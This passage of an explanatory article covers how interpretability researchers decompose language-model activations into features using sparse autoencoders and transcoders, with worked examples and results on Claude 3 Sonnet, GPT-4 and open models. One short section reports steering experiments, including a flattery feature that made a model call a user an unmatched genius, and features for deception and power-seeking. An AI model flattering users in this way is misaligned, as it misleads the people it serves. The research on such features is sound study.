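# Reverse-engineering the parameters of large neural networks to find the concepts and relations they encode

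## What a network's parameters are and why they are hard to read

Reverse-engineering a neural network means using the numbers it learned in training to work out how it turns inputs into outputs. This work is part of a field called mechanistic interpretability, which mostly studies large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of the field, divides the job into three steps: split the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and test those hypotheses. Researchers disagree most about the first step, because it isn't obvious what a network's parts are.

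Networks have to be reverse-engineered because nobody designs what they learn. Developers write a training procedure, and the abilities it produces can rely on methods that no person would have guessed. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. It used a method based on the Fourier transform, a technique for breaking a signal into waves, whereas a person would add and carry. Researchers recognised the method only after the network had learned it.

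### Parameters and activations

A parameter, or weight, is a number that a neural network learns in training and that stays fixed when people use the network. An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that the network computes while processing a particular input, so activations vary with the input.

Most parameters are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To apply a matrix to a list of activations, the network takes each row, multiplies every activation by the matching number in the row, and adds up the products. This sum, called the dot product, is large when the list of activations points in the same direction as the row, zero when the two are perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposite directions. Each row therefore measures how far the activations lie along one direction, and researchers say the row "reads" that direction.

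### One token through a transformer

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a language model small enough to describe completely. It is a transformer, the standard design for language models, with four layers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 50,277, and the model predicts the next token.

Suppose one of the tokens is "Paris". The model has a table with a row of 768 numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and it copies the row for "Paris". These numbers are the start of the residual stream at that position in the text. Each later step reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so the steps after it can use that result.

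The stream then passes through the first layer, which has an attention step and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) step. Attention brings in information from earlier positions. Each layer of this model has six attention heads that work in parallel. A head uses one matrix to compute a query from the stream at "Paris", a second to compute a key at every position up to that point, and a third to compute a value at each of those positions. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, converts the results into proportions that add up to one, and uses them to compute a weighted average of the values. A fourth matrix turns the average back into 768 numbers, which the model adds to the stream at "Paris".

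The MLP layer works on each position separately. Each of its 3,072 neurons reads the stream with its own row of 768 weights, which yields one number. The neuron passes that number through an activation function, a fixed curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. It then multiplies a second set of 768 weights by the result and adds the product to the stream. In symbols, a neuron with reading weights r and writing weights w computes a = f(r · x) from the stream x and adds a × w to it. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the vector w is fixed, and only the amount added depends on the text. Many newer models use neurons with two reading rows, one of which acts as a gate. The neuron multiplies the two readings together, so its activation can also be strongly negative.

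After four rounds of attention and MLP, the model compares the final stream at "Paris" with each token's row in the original table. The better the match, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token coming next.

Each layer has four attention matrices of 768 by 768 and two MLP matrices of 768 by 3,072, which together hold about 7.1 million weights. The four layers have 24 matrices and about 28 million weights. The token table adds another 39 million, for a total of about 67 million parameters.

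Models in wide use are far larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), some 42,000 times as many. When it launched in October 2026, it was the largest open model by parameter count (刘, *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新*, 2026). A model is open if anyone can download its weights, which outsiders need to study it from the inside. The French company Mistral released a model with 1 trillion parameters in the same month (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its parameters at a time. It replaces the single MLP of each layer with many alternative ones, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Kimi K3, the model from which it derives, uses 16 experts out of 896, according to Moonshot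 AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*.

### What counts as a concept and a relation

The activations at one position form a list of numbers, and a list of 768 numbers is a point in a space with 768 dimensions. Much of the field assumes that a network represents a concept as a direction in such a space. The stronger the concept is in the input, the further the activations extend along its direction, and when several concepts are present, their contributions add up. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, expresses this assumption as a formula. If concepts 1 and 2 are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are their directions. The paper gives a familiar example using lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives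 a list close to the one for "queen", as expected if gender and royalty each have a direction.

Researchers call such a direction a feature when some method has found it, but the word has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and worked with the one in which a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron. They also warned against becoming attached to any definition too early.

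A relation here is a weight, or a path of weights, through which one concept raises or lowers another. For example, a neuron might connect the concept "this text is in French" to the concept "the next token is a French word". Suppose the neuron's reading weights have a dot product of 0.8 with the direction of the first concept, and its writing weights have a dot product of 0.5 with the direction of the second. If the first concept has strength 2, the neuron's input is 1.6. The activation function used in the four-layer model turns 1.6 into about 1.5, and the neuron then raises the second concept by about 0.76. Real relations usually run through many neurons, and through attention heads that carry a concept from one position to another.

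### Why nobody can read the weights directly

A network's parameters are hard to read partly because they have no labels. Training repeatedly adjusts each weight by tiny amounts, in whichever direction improves the prediction, without recording what any weight is for. The file that holds the four-layer model doesn't mark row 1,207 of a matrix as the one that detects French. Size is not the main obstacle, since a computer can scan trillions of numbers quickly.

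The coordinates of the residual stream are also arbitrary. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, (3, 1), and a neuron reads it with the weights (2, 5). The result is 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. If both are rotated by 90 degrees, the stream becomes (−1, 3), the weights become (−5, 2), and the result is (−1) × (−5) + 3 × 2 = 11 again. Every number has changed, but the network behaves exactly as before. Elhage and colleagues argue more generally that applying a matrix M to the activations and its inverse to the weights that read them gives an identical model with different coordinates. There is therefore no reason to expect the 300th number in the residual stream to stand for anything in particular. Only directions can have meaning, and researchers have to find them.

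This argument does not apply to neurons. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change what the network computes. This could lead training to align concepts with individual neurons, but much of the field's dispute is about whether it does.

The activation function also makes parameters hard to read, because it makes the effect of a weight depend on everything else in the input. Suppose the French text that activates the neuron linking French text to French words is also a quotation about to close, and that this second concept lowers the neuron's input by 3. The input is now −1.4 and the activation is about −0.1, so the neuron has almost no effect on the French-word concept. The relation has vanished on this input, although the weights that formed it are unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues note that weights also have no effect when the current activations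 have no component along the direction the weights read.

A reader also can't understand the weights by studying one neuron at a time and adding up the findings. Elhage and colleagues use the example of computing an absolute value with ReLU, an activation function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. One neuron computes ReLU(x) and another computes ReLU(−x). The first responds only to positive inputs and the second only to negative ones, but their sum is the absolute value of x, its size regardless of sign, which a reader could not learn from either neuron alone.

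Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example dates from 2020, and *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the original description of it: a neuron in an image model that "responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". Early researchers had hoped that each neuron would respond to one recognisable thing, in line with the neuroscience view that the single nerve cell is the basic unit of the brain. The discovery of polysemantic neurons did most to turn the field away from studying individual neurons.

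Researchers tested whether such a neuron detects a single property that cats and cars share, as the guide *what are polysemantic neurons* describes. If the property were sleekness, other sleek things such as snakes and ferrets should also activate the neuron. The researchers generated many images that activated it strongly and found only cats and cars. This test can rule out only the shared properties that somebody thinks of, and Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field had misread this neuron and others like it. But the older interpretation, that these neurons respond to unrelated things, shaped more than a decade of work. Sharkey and colleagues cite reports of polysemantic neurons from 2015 onwards, and of polysemantic attention heads too. Liu, Miao and colleagues still described polysemanticity in language models as widespread in *NeuronScope* (2026).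 Tigges, Kowal and colleagues dispute the usual conclusion in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), but agree that neurons have long appeared too polysemantic to study directly.

### The superposition hypothesis

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. In a space of 768 dimensions, at most 768 directions can all be perpendicular to one another. Far more directions can fit if small overlaps are allowed, because almost any two directions in such a space are close to perpendicular. The typical overlap between two random directions is about 0.04, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

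This scheme causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it appears slightly active too. A worked example in two dimensions shows how a network can function despite this interference, and where the scheme fails.

A network can represent five on-or-off features, A to E, as directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. Neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, and directions two steps apart overlap by −0.81. To read the features back, the network takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, subtracts 0.31, sets any negative result to zero, and multiplies by 1.45 so that a lone feature comes out at full strength.

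| Features that are on | Raw readings for A, B, C, D, E | Readings after the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and C | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is on, the threshold removes all the interference and the readings are perfect. When A and B are on, the network detects only those two, but at 145% of their true strength. When A and C are on, their directions add up to a short arrow pointing at B, so the network misses both and detects B, which is off.

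Whether overlapping storage is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five features is on 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are on at once for only 2.3% of inputs. A network that gave A and B a dimension each and ignored C, D and E would lose information on 14% of inputs, so overlapping storage is much better in this case. If each feature is on half the time, two or more are on at once for 81% of inputs, and overlapping storage is nearly useless. Features that are rarely active are called sparse, and the hypothesis relies on most concepts being sparse. For example, few texts mention Paris, and even fewer mention both Paris and volcanoes.

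Elhage and colleagues tested this reasoning in 2022 on networks small enough to inspect completely. In their made-up inputs, each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the features into fewer dimensions and then recover them, and some features counted more than others in its score. One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions. A network without an activation function kept only the five most important features, however sparse the features were. A network with a ReLU at the output did the same when the features were always active. As the features became sparser, it began to store more than five, starting with the less important ones. At first it arranged them in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions, which works well because the ReLU removes negative interference.

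The arrangements were regular. With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the trained network placed them at the corners of a regular pentagon. It also learned a negative offset that cut off small interference, much as the threshold does in the worked example. If the researchers made one feature more frequent, the other four moved away from it. If they made it rare enough, the other four abruptly shifted into two opposite pairs and the network stopped storing the rare feature. The networks tended to give perpendicular directions to features that occur together, and directions that interfere to features that never do.

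These first networks had no neurons in the middle, only a space whose coordinates were as arbitrary as those of a residual stream, so Elhage and colleagues built another version with a ReLU on each middle unit. Many neurons represented a single feature each when features were frequent, but neurons began to represent several as features became sparser. Both kinds of neuron could occur in one network, which may explain why only some neurons in real models appear to represent a single feature. In a further experiment, the networks computed the absolute values of sparse features in superposition, which showed that they could compute with overlapping features as well as store them.

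The experiments proved that superposition can occur in networks whose features the researchers had chosen. They could not establish that it occurs in a language model, because nobody knows the true list of its features. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks, and suspected that the tidy geometry came partly from their set-up. Researchers still dispute how far real neurons behave this way. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

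Polysemanticity and superposition are easy to confuse, but the difference determines which remedies can work. A unit is polysemantic if it responds to things that seem unrelated. Superposition means that a network represents more features in a space than the space has dimensions. Either can occur without the other. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents only two features, cats and cars, along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neurons. Both neurons respond to cats and to cars, so both are polysemantic, but the features are not in superposition, and rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees would separate them perfectly. A neuron may also look polysemantic because it tracks one coherent concept for which people have no word. Conversely, a residual stream can hold features in superposition even though it has no neurons to be polysemantic.

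Rotating the axes cannot separate the features of a layer in superposition, because the layer has more features than dimensions. A plane has only two axes, so five directions in it cannot each have their own, and neither can 100,000 directions in a space of 768 dimensions. To separate the features, a researcher has to represent the activations in a larger space, with a dimension for each feature, and has to work out from the activations what those features are.

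## The view that a helper network must separate the concepts

From 2023, interpretability teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind separated overlapping features with a helper network, a second neural network built only to analyse the first. They held that this step had to come before any other. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) sets out Anthropic's reasoning. Neurons were unsuitable as the basic parts because too many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the team's small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Studying a whole layer at once is no easier, because the space of its possible states grows exponentially with its size. The team saw no way forward except to split the activations into parts that each make sense alone.

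In *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI argued that a sparse description, one with few active parts, should match a network's concepts better than its activations do. The activations are dense, with every number in use on every input, but only a few of the network's concepts are relevant to any one text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024), Huben, Cunningham and colleagues also started from the superposition hypothesis.

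An alternative would be to build language models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried this for a long time before giving up. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which removes superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A calculation shows why. Suppose that every text contains one of four equally common concepts, that each concept has its own correct next token, and that the model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron detects one concept, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability equally among three tokens. Its average loss, the measure of bad predictions that training reduces, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron detects two of the concepts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training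 therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. The team concluded that researchers have to separate the features afterwards, in a different network.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

These teams adopted the sparse autoencoder as their helper network. It rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few features, which are directions chosen from a long list called a dictionary.

Researchers first run a large amount of text through the network they want to study, without changing its weights, and record the activations at one place. Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion lists of activations from the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. The autoencoder learns only from these lists, without access to the text or the model's predictions.

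The autoencoder's first set of weights, the encoder, computes a strength for each feature. If x is the list of activations, the strength of feature i is

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where eᵢ is the row of weights that reads the feature and bᵢ is an offset that can act as a threshold. There are usually far more features than activations. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 features for the 512 neurons.

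The second set of weights, the decoder, holds a direction dᵢ for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results, along with a fixed offset c, to get a reconstruction of the activations:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the offsets to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. Researchers choose λ, and a larger value gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. In this version of the formula, every direction has length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

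The example of five features around a circle fits these formulas. Subtracting 0.31 from each reading, setting negative results to zero and multiplying by 1.45 is the same as using an encoder with eᵢ = 1.45 × dᵢ and bᵢ = −0.45. The table shows the results with c = 0 and λ = 0.1.

| Features that are on | Activation x | Encoder output | Reconstruction x̂ | Squared error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
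| A | (1, 0) | A = 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.10 |
| A and B | (1.31, 0.95) | A = 1.45, B = 1.45 | (1.89, 1.38) | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| A and C | (0.19, 0.59) | B = 0.45 | (0.14, 0.43) | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The last row has the lowest total loss, even though the autoencoder has detected a feature that is off and missed the two that are on. The correct answer, with A and C both at 1, would reconstruct the activation perfectly but have a penalty of 0.20, so training would not correct the mistake. A low loss therefore does not guarantee that the features are correct. Like overlapping storage, the method works only if such combinations of active features are rare.

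This example starts with the right directions, but a real autoencoder has to learn them. The sparsity penalty makes this possible. If the dictionary held horizontal and vertical directions instead, then when only B is on and the activation is (0.31, 0.95), the autoencoder would need two features with a total strength of 1.26, rather than the one feature of strength 1 it needs when the dictionary contains B's own direction. Most inputs that have any features on have only one, so the average penalty falls as the directions in the dictionary approach the true ones.

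Bricken and colleagues chose the autoencoder over more powerful mathematical methods partly because it can learn from very large datasets, and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features the network itself could not use. The autoencoder's encoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the network at reading overlapping features.

### Later versions of the method

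The sparsity penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. When only A is on, the total loss is (1 − f)² + 0.1f, which is lowest when f is 0.95, so the best-trained autoencoder would report A as slightly weaker than it is. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty. Their version, developed at OpenAI, keeps the k largest strengths on each input and sets the rest to zero:

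f = TopK(W(x − c))

where W is the matrix of reading weights. In the five-feature example, with reading weights equal to the directions and k = 1, a lone A comes out at exactly 1. With k = 2, however, the autoencoder also reports B or E at 0.31, because it has to fill the second place. The researcher chooses how many features are active, but the number is the same for a simple text as for a complicated one. At equal sparsity, Gao and colleagues got better reconstructions than with the original design, and the advantage grew with the size of the dictionary.

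Other designs let the number of active features vary. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a gated version that computes whether a feature is on separately from how strong it is. Another version, JumpReLU, learns a threshold for each feature, leaves strengths above it unchanged, and sets the others to zero. Its penalty depends only on how many features are active, so it does not cause shrinkage.

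Another problem with large dictionaries is that many features stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features could die this way. They started training with each feature reading the same direction it wrote, and they added a loss term that trained dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed. These changes reduced the share of dead features to 7% in their largest dictionary.

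No version reconstructs the activations exactly. The leftover error, x − x̂, is not broken down into features, and it may contain information the network uses. Gao and colleagues found that their results followed a clearer pattern if they assumed some error would remain however large the dictionary became. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, or noise.

### How a feature gets its meaning

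An autoencoder produces numbered directions without labels. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers start with the texts that activate it most strongly. They can read these texts themselves or ask a language model what the texts have in common. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes the second method.

The examples that activate a feature most strongly can mislead, so Bricken and colleagues tested a few features across their whole range of activation. One feature appeared to detect Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text. Of the tokens that activated it, 81% were in Arabic script. The share was 98% when the feature was strongly active but only 25% when it was barely active. The feature also missed some Arabic text, including several cases of the prefix "al-", but a second Arabic feature was active in exactly those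 places. No single neuron was equivalent to the feature. The neuron with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

A label can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scored high on an automated test because it covered every case where the feature was active, even though it also covered many where the feature was inactive. The risk grows with dictionary size, since larger dictionaries have more specific features.

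Measuring a feature's effect on the output is a separate test. It matters because an autoencoder that learns only from activations could pick up patterns in the text that the network never uses. Bricken and colleagues used ablation, which means removing a part to see what changes. They subtracted the Arabic feature's contribution from the activations and ran the rest of the model. Its predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, while its predictions of punctuation shared with other scripts sometimes improved. The autoencoder was not trained on these effects, so its training did not guarantee that the two kinds of evidence would agree.

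Researchers can also increase a feature's strength, which they call steering. In the method Hussein and colleagues describe, researchers encode the activations, change the strength of one feature, decode the result, and put it back into the model in place of the original activations. In the five-feature example, raising B from 0 to 1 when only A is on gives (1.31, 0.95), exactly the activation that occurs when A and B are both on. Raising B to 10 gives (4.09, 9.51), far from any activation that occurs naturally. Steering at such strengths is good evidence of what a direction can make a model do, but weaker evidence of what the direction does in normal use.

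### Millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

The one-layer model of 2023 was far weaker than any commercial system, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a large one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (May 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were dead, which left roughly 12 million in use.

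Many features were more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. Another responded to mistakes in computer code. It activated on division by zero and on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. A third responded to functions that add numbers, including functions that only call another function to do the adding.

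Steering produced effects that fitted these descriptions:

- When Templeton and colleagues fixed the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed strength, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.
- With the code-error feature turned up, the model reported an error in a correct program. With the feature at a strongly negative value, it gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault.
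- With the addition feature turned up, the model said that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returned 3, and explained that the function added its inputs.
- With a feature for flattery turned up, the model called a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" an unmatched genius. Without steering, it pointed out that the saying was old.

The team also found features for security flaws in code, deception and power-seeking. They warned against concluding much from these features, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying itself. They also wrote that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety.

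Directions that lay close together tended to have related meanings. Features for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco were near the bridge feature, and those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away. Larger dictionaries also divided concepts more finely. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. This complicates the idea that a network has one true list of features, because the number of San Francisco features depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses.

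Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. They estimated from this pattern that a dictionary would need about a billion live features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. A concept without its own feature may still be captured in the reconstruction, since several broader features can describe it together.

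Features also gave a first view of the steps behind an answer. Templeton and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much the model's preference for Sacramento over Albany fell. The five features with the largest effects stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the question was about his team's biggest rival instead, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. The Lakers feature ranked only 70th by how strongly it was active, so strength was a poor guide to importance. Templeton and colleagues described the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps. The test also measures only each feature's effect on the answer, so it can't establish that the Lakers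 feature activated the California one.

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues reported a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. They trained it on activations from 40 billion tokens, recorded five-sixths of the way through the model. One feature responded to statements that people or things are flawed, whether the text was about toddlers, churches or software. OpenAI acknowledged that many other features had no clear pattern, and that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid.

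The same work introduced a stricter way to measure the leftover error, the pretraining compute recovered. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions, its predictions became as bad as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. Earlier studies compared the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting all the activations to zero. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on that scale, because deleting the activations does so much harm that almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. OpenAI estimated that a full map of the concepts in the largest models might need billions or trillions of features.

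### Dictionaries for open models in 2025 and 2026

Only Anthropic and OpenAI could repeat the experiments on Claude and GPT-4, because nobody else had the weights. Later dictionaries for open models let outsiders do similar work. Google DeepMind built the most thorough set, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has JumpReLU autoencoders for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in every model, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million features. The team also trained the original autoencoders further on conversations to make versions for the models' chat variants.

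Researchers have also trained autoencoders on much larger models. In 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire published two for DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that reasons in writing before it answers. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes features for typical steps in reasoning, such as backtracking from a failed approach. Steering R1 was harder than steering earlier models. It worked only after the model had begun its reasoning with a phrase such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". When the researchers turned some features up too far, the model returned to its original behaviour, and it became incoherent only when they turned them up further. Goodfire suspects that the model detects its own confusion and corrects for it, but has not tested this systematically. Goodfire's later *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes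 an autoencoder trained on 3 billion lists of activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. The company used it to steer the model's reasoning as the model wrote it.

Alibaba has published autoencoders for its Qwen models. *Qwen-Scope* has 14 groups of them for seven models. Those for one 27-billion-parameter model were released in May 2026, according to Neuronpedia (2026), a website where anyone can browse features. Neuronpedia also lists dictionaries for OpenAI's gpt-oss, Llama 3.3 70B and Olmo 3 32B.

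A related helper network, the crosscoder, learns one dictionary for several lists of activations. Researchers join the lists end to end and train the crosscoder to reconstruct the combined list. The lists can come from different layers of one model, which helps when a feature is spread over several layers and separate autoencoders would find it repeatedly or only in part. The crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 each cover four layers of one model.

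The lists can also come from two models, such as a model before and after further training. If each model supplies 768 numbers, every direction in the dictionary has 1,536, half for each model. A feature with large numbers in both halves helps reconstruct the lists from both models. If one half is close to zero, the feature contributes to only one model's lists and may reflect something that the other model lacks. But a feature can also seem absent from a model because the crosscoder failed to learn it, so the comparison depends, as with any autoencoder, on the dictionary being good enough.

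Google DeepMind was one of the main suppliers of these resources, but as they grew, it gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, according to its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. The team still hoped that others would find the autoencoders useful. McDougall and colleagues were less interested in new designs than in using existing ones for practical tasks, such as finding out why a model behaves strangely. They also noted that researchers still had no agreed way to measure how good an autoencoder is.

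### From features back to parameters

A sparse autoencoder decomposes activations, not weights, so it can identify a direction that represents Arabic script without identifying the weights that produce or use it. OpenAI named this as a limitation of the sparse autoencoder it trained on GPT-4, which describes activations at a single point in the model.

Features do make some weights easier to read. Bricken and colleagues multiplied the direction of the Arabic feature by the output weights of the MLP layer, and then by the weights that turn the residual stream into predictions. This gave every token a score that estimates how much the feature raises or lowers its probability. Most scores were close to zero, but a small group of tokens, largely Arabic characters and fragments of them, scored clearly higher. The calculation is simple because the model has only one layer. In a deeper model, later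 layers also process the feature, and their effect varies with the input.

Interference makes even this calculation noisy. In the five-feature example, a weight that reads the direction of A also responds to C, even if the network doesn't use any relation between C and what A affects. Bricken and colleagues found signs of the same problem in their model. They trained a second model that differed only in its random starting weights, and found a closely matching Arabic feature. Both features had high scores for Arabic tokens, but their many small scores for other tokens were largely unrelated. The team suspected that the small scores were by-products of superposition and would have been zero if the network had had more room. Even after separating the activations into features, researchers must therefore still distinguish the relations that a network uses from those that exist only because its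 features overlap. In 2025, McDougall and colleagues still listed how the weights connect features in superposition, and how models handle the interference, as an open question.

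## Helper networks that trace how one concept leads to another

A dictionary of features lists concepts that a network represents, but it doesn't show how the network gets from one concept to the next. The Kobe Bryant test on Claude 3 Sonnet had this limit because it measured each feature's effect on the answer, not on other features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the researcher Chris Olah wrote that a year earlier, superposition would have topped the list of open problems, and how to turn understandable pieces into an understanding of the whole model might have come second. Researchers had since made progress on superposition with sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic's team moved on to relations between features.

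Autoencoders can't easily show how one concept leads to another. Suppose one autoencoder finds a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP layer, and another finds a feature after the layer that the surname feature seems to influence. The influence passes through many neurons, each with its own activation function, so its strength depends on what else is in the text. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an experiment on one input can show only that the surname feature mattered for that input. English surnames might have the same effect, and other texts might contain Polish surnames without activating the second feature.

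### Transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues got around the neurons by replacing the layer. A transcoder is a helper network that receives the same input as an MLP layer and learns to imitate its output, using features of which few are active at once. For an input x, the activation of feature i and the transcoder's output are

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

TC(x) = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

where eᵢ is the direction the feature reads and dᵢ the direction it writes. Training reduces

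loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

These formulas are almost the same as those of a sparse autoencoder, but a transcoder is trained to predict what the layer will add to the residual stream rather than to reproduce its own input.

The connection between two transcoder features follows from the way the stream works. Every layer adds its result to the stream, so a later feature reads the sum of everything written so far. An earlier feature's share of that sum is zᵢdᵢ. The later feature takes the dot product of the whole sum with its own reading direction e, which is the same as taking the dot product with each share and adding up the results. The earlier feature therefore contributes

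zᵢ × (dᵢ · e)

The activation zᵢ varies with the text. The connection strength, dᵢ · e, depends only on the transcoders' weights.

For example, suppose the stream has three numbers. A feature for Dallas writes the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a feature for Texas in a later layer reads the direction (0.5, 0.5, −0.2). The connection strength is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0 × (−0.2) = 0.7. If the Dallas feature has an activation of 2, it adds 1.4 to the input of the Texas feature. A third feature, for US states in general, writes (0.2, 0, −1). Its connection strength to the Texas feature is 0.3, so with an activation of 1 it adds 0.3, and the total input is 1.7. If the Texas feature has a threshold of 1, it is active. Without the Dallas feature, its input would be only 0.3 and it would stay off. Effects on a feature's input add up, and the only nonlinear step is the threshold.

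This arithmetic doesn't work directly with attention, because the proportions in which a head combines earlier positions depend on the text. Most models also rescale the stream before each layer reads it. Researchers therefore run the model once on the text they are studying, record the proportions and scales, and treat them as constants. Each head then only multiplies by fixed numbers. If a head gives a share p of its attention to the position of the earlier feature, and V and O are its value and output matrices, the contribution is zᵢ × p × (OVdᵢ · e). Suppose a head gives half its attention to the position of "Dallas", and its matrices map the Dallas direction to a vector whose dot product with the direction the Texas feature reads is 0.6. The head then adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 to the Texas feature at the later position.

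Transcoder features were about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random features of each kind from a model with 410 million parameters, without knowing which kind each was. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. They could also learn what some transcoder features detect from the weights alone. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, they calculated how strongly each token in the vocabulary would activate it directly. The tokens near the top included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which are all surname endings.

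### Cross-layer transcoders

A network often repeats or strengthens the same concept over several layers, and separate transcoders represent each repetition as another feature. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, dealt with this by training one cross-layer transcoder for a whole model. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer but can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The imitation of the MLP output at layer L is the sum

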